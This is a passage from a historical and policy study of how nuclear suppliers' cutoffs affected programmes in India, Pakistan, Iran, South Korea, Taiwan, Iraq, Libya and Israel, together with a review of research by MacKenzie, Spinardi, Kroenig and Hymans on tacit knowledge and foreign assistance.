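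Including a possible delay to the reactor, French policy set the project back by anywhere from almost nothing to about two and a half years. The delay was probably a year or less, because French policy was not the only cause of problems at Dimona. American inspectors found confusion and low morale among the staff there in January 1965, a year after the French had handed over the reactor. Buying uranium from Argentina cost money but probably caused no delay, since the reactor could start on uranium from France.

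### A contract is harder to stop than a government

Israel lost less of its partner's help than China did. China had to finish its plants after Soviet engineers left, whereas France withdrew only its officials and let Saint-Gobain go on building the most important plant in the Israeli project for about five years. Much of the French help was still arriving, so a small delay is weak evidence that Israeli know-how had replaced it.

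Other links also survived. Israel had a contract with a French aviation company to develop a missile able to carry a nuclear warhead. In May 1964 American and British ministers asked Couve to stop sharing nuclear secrets. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. Asks France Not to Share Nuclear Secrets* cited French sources who said France had not yielded and was still sharing nuclear research with Israel.

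The case illustrates well how many people must cooperate for a cutoff to work. De Gaulle could give an order to the CEA, but to stop Dimona he also had to make private firms break contracts that Israel was paying for and prevent French engineers from taking jobs with a new employer. He may not have tried very hard. The French state could stop a company when it wanted to, as it showed later when France withdrew from a contract for a reprocessing plant in Pakistan.

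If France had completely cut off help to Israel in 1960, the delay would probably have been much longer. American inspectors thought in 1964 that Israel would need two or three years to build a separation plant and a device without outside help, but by then it had a finished reactor and French-trained staff, neither of which it had in 1960. China's plutonium reactor, barely begun when the Soviets left, took eight more years to yield weapon-grade material, partly because the government had paused the project. Israel had far fewer engineers than China, and a complete break in 1960 could easily have delayed it by three years or more.

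After the French stepped back, the Israelis ran the reactor from 1964 and the reprocessing plant from about 1966. The CEA had received cash for its know-how, and France could not take back the training. The Israelis also seem to have designed the weapon. Herter told the British in November 1960 of unconfirmed reports that France might be giving Israel the know-how for crude bombs. But Goldschmidt believed that contacts between the two countries' weapons researchers had ended when de Gaulle came to power, before France had tested a bomb of its own. If he was right, the bomb design, which is the part of the Israeli project we know least about, also owed the least to France.

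## Later cutoffs and the programmes that stopped, 1974–2026

Historians have studied how Britain, France, China and Israel lost their nuclear partners largely because all four built the bomb, so these cases are a biased sample. If ten governments lost a nuclear partner and four built the bomb anyway, readers of a history covering only those four might conclude that cutoffs never work.

Lists of cutoffs also have a less obvious bias, because suppliers usually threaten to leave before they do. A government that badly wants a bomb ignores the threat and loses the supplier, while one that is willing to go without one gives in. The lists therefore contain mostly determined governments and omit the threats that worked best.

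Seven later programmes are a fairer test than the earlier ones, but they are not a random sample either, because each got far enough to alarm another government. Any programme that stopped counts against the claim that former partners finish their programmes even after being cut off. The claim that know-how cannot be taken back is harder to disprove, because engineers can keep their skills after their government stops its programme.

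### India after Canada left

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as foreign aid, and paid $9.5 million of the roughly $17 million cost. According to CCNR's *Past CANDU Sales* (1996), a critical history from a Canadian campaign group, the reactor was modelled on NRX, the heavy-water reactor at Chalk River. The United States supplied the heavy water, and CIRUS started up in July 1960. India promised to use it peacefully, but Canada did not insist on outside inspection. The National Security Archive describes the safeguards as minimal, which left India wide scope to make plutonium for explosives.

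India exploded a device containing CIRUS plutonium on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Four days later Canada suspended nuclear shipments and cooperation. According to The Statesman, this was only a suspension because a divided Canadian government still hoped to resume the partnership. The two sides negotiated for two years over stricter safeguards before Canada ended cooperation on 18 May 1976.

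India had finished its first device before it lost Canada as a partner, so the case is no evidence that a state can complete a bomb after a cutoff. Canada had certainly supplied the CIRUS reactor and could not get it back, and the reactor ran until 2010. But a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2006) overstates Canada's role when it calls Canada, more than any Indian scientist, the "true mother" of the Indian bomb, since India added a reprocessing plant and the design of the device.

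The cutoff did much more harm to India's power stations. Canada had agreed in 1963 to supply a power reactor in Rajasthan, and gave India the design information free of charge. A 1966 agreement covered a second reactor. The first began operating in 1972, nine years after its agreement. The second was still under construction when the Canadians stopped work, and it started only in 1981. If it had also taken nine years, it would have started in 1975, so the cutoff may have delayed it by about six years. That estimate is too high if the second reactor was already running late, which is quite possible because Indian firms were supplying 75 percent of it, compared with 55 percent of the first.

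The Tribune reports that Indian scientists struggled for years to master the Canadian technology before they could reproduce it. CCNR's dates are consistent with this: India ordered two reactors of the same type for Madras in 1967 and 1971, and they took 17 and 15 years to enter service. By 1996 India had six working reactors that its own engineers had modelled on the Canadian ones. The delays probably also reflect priorities, since India never pursued electricity as urgently as Britain and China pursued their bombs.

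India's know-how also became outdated. India kept using a pressure-tube alloy that Canada had used only in its early reactors, and the first Indian reactor with the newer alloy entered service in 1995. In 1994 a former head of the Canadian reactor business warned the IAEA that a tube in Rajasthan could rupture at any time. A supplier that leaves loses influence over safety as well as policy, and Canada came to regret this. Martin's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation* dates the first quiet contacts between the two countries to 1989. Sidhartha's *India, Canada sign civil nuclear pact* reports that they signed a new civil nuclear agreement in 2010.

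### Pakistan's two routes

Pakistan lost two suppliers in two years. One was Canada, which had built a power reactor near Karachi and ended cooperation in December 1976 after the two countries failed to agree on stricter safeguards. Pakistani engineers learned to make the fuel themselves and ran the reactor until 2021.

The French cutoff threatened Pakistan's bomb programme more directly. The engineering firm that had grown out of Saint-Gobain's nuclear work at Marcoule and Dimona had contracted to design a large reprocessing plant at Chashma. After India's test, the United States pressed France to withdraw. France first proposed changing the process so the plant would not produce pure plutonium. Pakistan refused, and in 1978 France pulled out. Pakistan already had most of the drawings but lacked much of the equipment, and the plant stood unfinished for decades.

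Yet the cutoff probably did not delay Pakistan's bomb, because Pakistan was also enriching uranium. A state that follows both routes needs only one of them to succeed. If enriched uranium will be ready at date U and plutonium at date P, the state has fissile material at

M = min(U, P)

A cutoff that delays a country's plutonium does not delay its first bomb if the country gets highly enriched uranium sooner. Pakistan had highly enriched uranium by about the mid-1980s. It did not have a reactor free of international inspection until 1998, and it separated plutonium in quantity only around 2000. Even a finished French reprocessing plant would have had little fuel that Pakistan could openly divert to weapons.

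Pakistan owed its faster route to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who joined an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam in 1972. The laboratory worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, an enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up under a 1970 treaty. Urenco enriched uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that use far less electricity than gaseous diffusion. In late 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at Urenco's Dutch site, translating German design documents. He had already written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help. He went home at the end of 1975 with copied drawings and the names of the firms that made the parts.

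The list of firms was about as useful as the drawings. Pakistan could not make many of the parts at first, and European companies sold them, sometimes legally. Even with the drawings and the list, Pakistani engineers took most of a decade after Khan's return to produce uranium fit for a weapon. China also appears to have supplied a tested bomb design in the early 1980s, which would have saved Pakistan some design work, but the design was not the bottleneck.

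Urenco's three governments had no cooperation with Pakistan to cut off. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons, though a conviction would not have brought the drawings back. From the late 1980s Khan and a network of businessmen sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so know-how that three European governments had meant to share among themselves reached at least four other governments.

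### Iran and the Chinese drawings

In the 1990s, China agreed to build a plant for Iran at Isfahan that would convert processed uranium ore into the gas needed for enrichment. In October 1997, under American pressure and wanting access to American civilian reactor technology, China promised to drop the project, but it had already given Iran the design information.

Iran built the plant itself, told the IAEA about it in 2000, and made its first uranium gas there in 2004. The delay is hard to estimate because nobody has published a firm date by which China would have finished the plant. It may have mattered little, since the gas was ready before Iran was running centrifuges in any number. Iran announced its first enriched uranium from Natanz, its main enrichment site, only in April 2006, partly because it had suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany. The centrifuge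 designs had come from Khan's network, which China's promise did not affect.

China therefore stopped further help but took back nothing it had already provided, much as the Soviet Union had done at Lanzhou. Iran moved more slowly than China had, but it was not openly racing for a bomb, though the IAEA and Western governments believe it ran an organised weapons programme until 2003.

### South Korea and Taiwan give in

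President Park Chung Hee of South Korea began secret weapons research in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops and he doubted that it would protect his country. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and sought a Canadian research reactor of the same family as CIRUS. The Indian test made France and Canada look reckless as suppliers.

American officials told Park that the reprocessing plant would endanger loans for a power station and, more seriously, the whole security relationship. South Korea itself cancelled the French contract in January 1976 and wound down most of the weapons work over the next few years.

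South Korea lacked a reprocessing plant, the facility that mattered most, but it went on to build one of the world's largest nuclear power industries. It could surely have built a reprocessing plant too if a later government had been willing to quarrel with Washington. Its scientists kept some of the know-how. In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that they had separated a tiny quantity of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000.

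Taiwan got much further, because Canada completed a research reactor there in 1973. The reactor closely resembled CIRUS, which Canada had supplied to India, and both countries trained people to run their reactors, so the two programmes make an unusually good comparison. India used the plutonium in a bomb, but Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons, reactor fuel and protection from China, and it gave way each time the Americans objected.

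In 1976 and 1977 the United States made Taiwan dismantle a small reprocessing laboratory. Ten years later Taiwanese scientists began building another. Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of the nuclear research institute who had been passing information to the CIA, fled to the United States in January 1988. Washington then had Taiwan shut down the reactor, return its American heavy water and ship used fuel to the United States.

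This came closer to recall than anything Britain's or China's former partners achieved. After 1988 Taiwan could no longer run the reactor, but its engineers kept their knowledge. They had shown this by starting a second laboratory after losing the first, and the Americans had to keep watching them.

### Iraq and Libya

France sold Iraq a large research reactor in the 1970s, and Italy supplied laboratories where Iraqis could practise handling radioactive fuel. Israel bombed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started up. The reactor had been under inspection, and French technicians on the site would probably have noticed an attempt to make plutonium. After the bombing, Iraq secretly turned to enriching uranium and put thousands of people to work on it.

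Iraq had a good deal of know-how. American publications described the electromagnetic method that Oak Ridge had used during the war, and in the late 1980s German engineers with experience of European centrifuges sold Iraq drawings and advice. But the programme's managers split the work among competing projects and promised Saddam Hussein more than they could deliver. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, Iraq had spent about a decade on enrichment and had enriched nowhere near enough uranium for a bomb.

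Inspectors then spent years finding and destroying the plants and removing the material, but they only questioned the scientists. The American-led group that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no serious attempt to restart the programme and judged that Iraq's ability to do so had steadily decayed since 1991. This is the best evidence in these cases against assuming that know-how stays usable just because nobody takes it away. Without plants to work in or a project to work on, the Iraqis gradually became less able to use theirs.

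Libya bought most of its programme from Khan's network, which supplied complete centrifuges, thousands of parts, uranium gas and drawings of a Chinese bomb. By 2003 Libyan technicians had assembled a few small groups of centrifuges but had enriched nothing. They told inspectors that they had nobody competent to evaluate the bomb drawings. In December 2003, after Western governments intercepted a shipload of centrifuge parts, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up the programme. American aircraft removed the drawings and the most sensitive equipment the next month.

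The Libyan case came closest to a complete recall, and it succeeded because Libya had so little know-how to give up. It had received documents and machines without the trained people who could make them work.

### Why these four programmes stopped

A shortage of outside help is the weakest explanation for the failures. Libya had drawings that Penney's team in Britain would have valued, and Taiwan had a working reactor. Only South Korea clearly lacked a major component when it stopped, and it had the industry to build one eventually.

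The decision to stop explains South Korea and Taiwan much better than the denial of know-how does. American pressure worked there because the United States could withdraw things besides nuclear help that both governments valued more than a bomb. The Soviet Union had little such leverage over China by 1960, and the United States in 1946 was not threatening to abandon Britain if it built a reactor. The evidence that cutoffs work as threats is a good deal stronger than the evidence that they work by denying know-how.

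Poor organisation explains why Libya's programme failed and much of why Iraq's was slow before 1991, but not why Iraq ended with nothing. A badly run programme can still succeed if it has enough time, as Pakistan's rival nuclear agencies showed. Iraq ran out of time because it invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

These explanations overlap. Gaddafi might have kept a programme that was about to produce a bomb, so poor organisation probably made his decision easier. Seoul might have resisted longer if the French plant had already been running. None of the four involved a government that wanted to continue, had competent engineers and the freedom to work, and failed only because a supplier withdrew.

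### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States have tried to destroy by force the nuclear capability that no supplier could take back from Iran. They bombed its main nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025 and attacked the country again from 28 February 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The damaged Isfahan complex includes the conversion plant whose design began with the Chinese drawings.

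Israel also killed people who knew how to run Iran's nuclear programme. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, reports that the June 2025 attacks killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. By July 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was claiming that Israel had killed 20 over the previous year, according to CCTV's *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026).

Twenty people are a small share of Iran's thousands of nuclear workers, but Britain's whole mission at Los Alamos was no bigger. If Iran's weapon designers were a similarly small group, the killings could have badly hurt that part of the work. But Iran has had more than twenty years to train successors, and outside experts told reporters that it had other scientists able to continue. Agahi argues that such killings slow technical work without erasing what the dead had already taught others. Agahi's main precedent is the assassination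 of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, in November 2020, after which Iran's parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and less inspection. That response is evidence about Iranian politics more than about know-how, since a state can enrich more uranium while its weapons research suffers.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has repeatedly argued that bombing cannot erase Iran's nuclear knowledge. In May 2026 he told an audience at the Milken Institute (2026) that bombing could do a lot of damage but that "you cannot unlearn" what you have learned. In March, The Jerusalem Post reported, he called reconstruction "very possible" because Iran would not need to repeat the research. The same week, in CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"*, he accepted that the strikes had set the programme back considerably but distrusted attempts to measure the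 delay in days or months.

At the end of June 2025, he estimated that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again in "a matter of months" (Michigan Public, 2025). Sixteen months later, he told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no activity to repair or reconstruct any of the damaged facilities (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026).

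These statements do not really conflict, because the first was about what Iran could do and the second was about what it had done at particular sites. Iran had good reason not to rebuild a plant that the Americans might bomb again. Unlike a supplier that has only withdrawn, an attacker can keep threatening to destroy new equipment, so the delay may last only as long as the threat.

It is also possible that Iran is working somewhere else. The IAEA does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it holds nuclear material. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the 2025 strikes began. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the "increasing concern" about the plant that the agency expressed in a confidential report of 13 November. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since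 June 2025, and this month's report repeats Iran's position that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead under threat of attack.

Iran's enriched uranium may matter more than its knowledge. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapon grade and, by Grossi's estimate, enough for as many as ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran has verified what happened to it. If most of it survived, Iran lost the plants but kept their most valuable product. Making fissile material is usually the bottleneck in building a bomb, and Iran had already done most of that work.

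People with very different interests agree that the know-how remains. An official of Iran's atomic energy organisation insisted in Press TV's *Iran says attacks cannot destroy nuclear science* (2026) that Iran would not abandon its programme. Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli security official, said in Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026) that the expertise had survived, along with some centrifuges. In mid-November Ephraim Asculai, a veteran of Israel's atomic energy commission, told Shimon Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that the strikes had caused a significant delay but that Iran still had the resources to rebuild. Each has a reason to stress what survived. Iran wants to discourage further attacks, Israelis want their government to stay alert, and Grossi wants his inspectors back. But none of the American or Israeli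 claims of success depends on Iranians having lost their know-how. When Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, called the enrichment programme "obliterated" in March, she cited buried tunnel entrances and the absence of rebuilding.

The attacks may have changed what Iran wants. At the same conference as Vilan, Sima Shine, a former head of research at Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that the dominant voices in Iran now call nuclear weapons a necessity, though she was not certain that Iran would build them. Danny Citrinowicz, who once ran the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, thought the strikes had not fundamentally changed Iran's motivation. On either view, Iran differs from South Korea, which stopped its programme in 1976 because an ally offered protection and could withdraw it.

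Agahi recommends paying more attention to what scientists do after a programme ends. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills, and in 1992 they helped set up the International Science and Technology Center to give them civilian work. The centre accepted that the scientists would keep their know-how and tried to reduce the chance that they would use it for another bomb.

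| Case | What had been shared | What ended it, and when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Canadian research reactor and power-reactor designs | Canada's suspension in 1974 and termination in 1976 | Bomb test came first, in May 1974; a power reactor perhaps six years late; Indian-built versions from 1984 |
| Pakistan, plutonium | Most drawings for a French reprocessing plant | France's withdrawal in 1978 | Plutonium in quantity only around 2000; probably no delay to the bomb |
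| Pakistan, uranium | Nothing officially; Khan took Urenco drawings and suppliers' names in 1975 | No cooperation to end | Weapon-grade uranium by about the mid-1980s; tests in 1998; sales to other states |
| Iran, conversion plant | Chinese design information | China's withdrawal in 1997 | First uranium gas in 2004; no known bomb |
| South Korea | Power-reactor technology and training | American pressure; cancellation of the French plant in 1976 | No bomb; small experiments in 1982 and 2000 |
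| Taiwan | Canadian research reactor, American heavy water | American pressure in 1976–77 and 1988 | No bomb; reactor shut, heavy water returned |
| Iraq | French reactor, Italian laboratories, German centrifuge advice | Israeli bombing in 1981; war and inspections from 1991 | No bomb; ability to restart decayed |
| Libya | Centrifuges and bomb drawings from Khan's network | Libya's own decision in December 2003 | No bomb; equipment and drawings removed from 2004 |
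| Iran, attacks | Know-how from China and Khan, and decades of its own work | Strikes and killings of scientists since June 2025 | Main plants destroyed or badly damaged; no repairs seen by October 2026; know-how remains, uranium unaccounted for |

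## Research on foreign help and hands-on skill, 1995–2026

Iraq's ability to restart its nuclear programme decayed after 1991, even though nobody took the Iraqis' knowledge away. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, had already argued that something similar could happen to any nuclear weapons programme, including the American one. Political scientists have since compared many countries to find out whether foreign help enables a state to build nuclear weapons, and how much depends on good management instead.

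### The argument that the bomb could be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) disputed the common objection that nuclear disarmament could not last because nobody can uninvent the bomb. They argued that this holds only for written knowledge, which will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge fades when people stop practising and is lost when they die without training anyone. Anyone who wanted it back would have to relearn it by trial and error, which need not be any easier than learning it the first time. If bomb-making depends on such knowledge, a long enough pause, perhaps two generations, would force even a state with complete drawings to reinvent much of the weapon.

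They had three kinds of evidence, presented at length in the version MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. The first was the Manhattan Project. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber explained the idea of an atomic bomb to the first recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures, and some physicists thought the rest would be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to join because he thought only producing the material would be difficult. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much came from engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

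MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave, but they insisted that they still needed judgement. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the explosion came within 25 percent of it. One had tried to write everything he knew into a secret textbook and found that he couldn't. A newcomer with the right physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. One interviewee counted about 50 good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, and 80 at the peak around 1976. (Dennis gives 50 as the number at the height of the Cold War, which is probably too low.)

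Manufacturing also required judgement. For each weapon system, factories sent Livermore 150 to 200 queries a month about parts with small nicks or scratches, and a designer had to decide whether the damage mattered.

Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive for stressing their own judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi checked for this possible bias. They found that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. This suggests that the witnesses were honest, but it is weaker evidence that a beginner needs the same skill, since most of the designers had worked on compact, highly refined weapons that left little room for error.

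### How hard later programmes found the work

The remaining evidence comes from how nuclear weapons spread to other countries. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, no later programme was much quicker than the first, which suggests that drawings and textbooks were not enough to build a bomb.

| State | Development began | First test or weapon | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
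| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| Israel | About 1957 | About 1968 | 11 |

Some of these starting dates are too late. Britain and France had both decided to produce plutonium at least a year earlier, so both took longer than five years.

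Even states that tried to copy an existing bomb had to redo much of the work. The Soviet designers had a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, but they still repeated the calculations and experiments. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. British planners also underestimated the staff they would need. In November 1944 they expected a post-war research establishment for both reactors and weapons to need fewer than 400 people. By the start of 1952 the British programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

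But the length of a programme is a poor measure of how hard it is to design a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that every programme except Livermore's also had to make its own fissile material, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. The problem is probably worse than they allow, because fissile material was usually the bottleneck and most of the extra years went into the factories that made it. Running those factories also takes tacit knowledge, but MacKenzie and Spinardi concentrated on weapon designers.

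MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) also report evidence that weakens their own argument that designing nuclear weapons takes hands-on skill. As far as they could establish, every foreign programme's first test succeeded, whereas Livermore failed twice despite having all the files from Los Alamos. North Korea's weak first explosion in 2006 is a later exception. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a new nuclear state has good reason to choose a cautious design and Livermore was trying something new. Still, if design skill were as hard to acquire as the strongest version of the argument implies, more foreign first tests should have failed.

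They also give other reasons why the bomb could be only partly uninvented. Everyone now knows that it works, so a new programme can concentrate on one fissile material instead of trying everything. Engineers can learn to handle that material in the nuclear power industry, and some of the other skills are common in conventional weapons work. Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, because three of the four countries that followed the United States took that step faster than it had.

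The most worrying exception is a crude bomb. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build one reasonably quickly, and say South Africa did this to some extent. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, had argued in the 1970s that making a crude bomb would be easy for anyone who got hold of the material. He later put his name to an analysis that gave much more weight to the skills required. The disagreement remains open because nobody is known to have tried.

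### Why knowledge that nobody can take back can still disappear

A former partner cannot disable a working programme by taking back know-how, but the programme can lose that know-how over years as its people retire, take other jobs or have nothing to practise on. When the United States cut Britain off in 1946, Britain kept what Penney had learned at Los Alamos. If Attlee's government had sent him back to a university and built nothing, there would have been little left to use by the 1970s.

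A cutoff can even strengthen tacit knowledge, because people who lose their teachers have to solve the problems themselves, as Goldschmidt did in Montreal. An outsider who wants a programme's know-how to fade therefore has to stop the work for a long time, as the inspectors did in Iraq, and not just withdraw help.

Dennis concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge only slows a determined government's programme. He thinks a government with money, time and a civilian nuclear industry will be hard to stop, and gives North Korea as an example. The delay still gives opponents time for diplomacy or sanctions, but it also gives the programme a reason to hire skilled people from abroad. Dennis cites public reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as a teacher, though the case is disputed.

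Dennis's view is mostly compatible with the 1995 argument. Skills gradually fade when a government stops practising them, but a determined government can rebuild them. The two positions conflict only over a state that disarmed and later changed its mind. MacKenzie and Spinardi hope that rebuilding would then take long enough for other countries to notice, especially if the state had to make new fissile material. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, develops this hope into a policy, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of taking apart a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

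The United States has lost and rebuilt some nuclear weapons know-how without disarming. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials refurbishing an old warhead no longer knew how to make one of its materials. They had few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood it had left. They recovered it after spending tens of millions of dollars and about a year. This was a serious nuisance for a rich country with working laboratories, but it fell far short of uninventing the weapon.

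People who are losing a skill may not notice. During a voluntary three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, some senior designers left and their younger colleagues came to trust the computer predictions more. When testing resumed, they found they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and former staff to discuss its future, and several feared this would happen again. One said plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons.

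### Does foreign help get a state to the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi looked closely at a few programmes, while Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, used statistics to compare states from 1945 to 2000. He studied "sensitive nuclear assistance", which the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of his later book defines as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapon-grade material or the plants that make it. The term excludes ordinary help with power stations.

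Kroenig gives four reasons to expect such help to matter. A recipient can start from a proven design, learn from foreigners who have already made the mistakes, and save money, because suppliers with strategic motives often charge little. It may also finish before its opponents can organise against it, as Israel did. In a statistical analysis that controlled for other influences on whether states want the bomb or can build it, he found that recipients were more likely to acquire it, as were states above a certain level of industrial development.

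The finding rests on only nine states that acquired nuclear weapons in those years, three of which (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. With so few cases, the result depends heavily on how each one is classified. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in a review that Kroenig's definition leaves out Britain's part in the Manhattan Project, although the Americans essentially accepted that it would lead to a British bomb. Counting Britain would raise the total to four out of nine. The definition also excludes the French scientists from Montreal, because no state sponsored the transfer. The data therefore omit much of the know-how that survived the early cutoffs.

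The effect of help is also hard to separate from the effect of determination. Governments that badly want a bomb are the ones that ask for reprocessing plants, and suppliers may prefer customers who look able to use them. Kroenig contrasts Israel with Egypt, which asked the Soviet Union and China for help from the 1960s, got none and has no bomb. But if Moscow and Beijing refused because they doubted Egypt's ability or commitment, that weakness may explain the lack of a bomb better than the refusal does. Libya and Iran did receive help from Pakistan. Kroenig cited an American estimate that Iran might be able to produce weapons as early as 2009, but as of 2026 it has no known bomb.

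Kroenig's result supports the idea that this kind of help matters, but it measures the chance of getting the bomb, not how much time the help saved. Estimating that still requires the history of a single plant such as Lanzhou.

Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, is much more sceptical. By Kroenig's account, Montgomery argued in 2005 that recipients would still struggle without the tacit knowledge that comes from long experience of a weapons programme. He has since gone further, arguing that assistance often impedes the programmes it is meant to help. Some episodes fit this view. China's weapons institute lost time waiting for the Soviet model bomb, and Libya bought machines that its technicians could not use. But Libya would hardly have got further without the machines, and China's loss was small compared with what it gained at Lanzhou. These cases suggest that help can waste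 a programme's time, but they do not show that the programme would have been faster alone.

The two sides disagree most clearly about the same facts in the case of Pakistan. Kroenig reports a common belief that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing its bomb without Chinese plans. Dennis, citing press reports, says that in 1982 China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs, but thinks the plans and uranium together hardly sped Pakistan up because its engineers still had to learn to build a weapon.

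If those reports are right, Pakistan is better evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument than most of their own cases. Pakistan, unusually, had a proven design and the material at the same time, so neither should have held it up. Yet Kroenig dates its first assembled weapon to 1990. Politics could explain part of the delay, because Pakistan risked losing American aid and may have kept the uranium in reserve. But American officials also told reporters that Pakistani engineers needed several years to master the design. China's help with enrichment was more useful. According to Kroenig, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working, so the Pakistanis could learn by running it alongside them.

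### Management and motivation

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans asks why at least half the nuclear weapons projects begun since 1970 have failed, and why the successful ones have generally taken far longer than expected, even though nuclear technology has become easier to obtain. He blames rulers who interfere with their scientists, threaten them and demand quick results, because this destroys the professional spirit that the work needs. He compares Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina in detail.

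Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, ordered a bomb after India's test in 1974 and never got one. China is the model of success. According to the summary published by the Carnegie Endowment, Marshal Nie Rongzhen was an organisational "genius" who had the freedom to let his scientists work, and they succeeded in about half a decade. That half-decade must have started around the time Soviet aid ended. Nie's management and the Soviet machines both contributed, and a single case cannot show how much each mattered. Mao's purges and the Great Leap Forward also make China an odd example of rulers leaving professionals alone, unless Nie shielded the weapons programme from most of the upheaval.

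The Carnegie reviewer accepts that management matters but notes that Hymans wants to prove a much more ambitious general theory. Four detailed histories can make it believable that bad management ends nuclear projects, and that explanation fits Iraq very well. But they cannot show how often other projects failed because of bad management rather than foreign pressure or a change of mind. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, stopped because the United States insisted.

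Those two cases support the view that nuclear supply can help prevent proliferation. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, argues that statistical studies of dangerous help overshadow this effect. A customer that depends on a supplier for reactors and fuel could lose both by pursuing a bomb. The same assistance can therefore make a bomb easier to build and give the supplier a way to stop it, provided the supplier acts before the customer can manage alone.

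### When know-how survives a cutoff

Foreign help may be useful only to an organisation able to absorb it, which would reduce the disagreement among Kroenig, Montgomery and Hymans. The programmes that lost a partner or came under attack offer evidence of what such an organisation needs.

| Programme | Trained people working together | Institution that kept them | Access to the bottleneck | Result |
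|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain after 1946 | Los Alamos veterans and many recruits | Harwell, Risley and Penney's laboratory | Built its own reactors | Bomb in 1952 |
| France after 1946 | Montreal veterans and their pupils | CEA | Built Marcoule | Bomb in 1960 |
| China after 1960 | Engineers trained by Soviet experts, physicists trained abroad | Nuclear ministry and weapons institute | Had most of Lanzhou already | Bomb in 1964 |
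| Israel after 1960 | French-trained staff | Dimona | French firm finished the reprocessing plant | Crude device by 1967 |
| Taiwan after 1988 | Experienced research institute | Institute survived, weapons work did not | Reactor shut, fuel removed | No bomb |
| Iraq after 1991 | Thousands at first | Weapons programme ended | Plants destroyed | Ability decayed |
| Libya before 2004 | Very few | Weak | Bought centrifuges but enriched nothing | No bomb |

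A country could have only a few people who had worked with its former partner. Britain had about 20 from Los Alamos, and France had four from Montreal. They were valuable mainly because they could teach others and knew which approaches had failed, and each government had to build a much larger staff around them. France had more than 750 people working on the weapon alone in 1957 and tripled that number within two years.

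The veterans also had to work together. The American designers described judgement as belonging to a group, since senior colleagues review each proposal and nobody understands every part. Twenty veterans scattered among twenty universities would each have kept only part of the knowledge, which is why Penney's first step, pooling their notes, was important.

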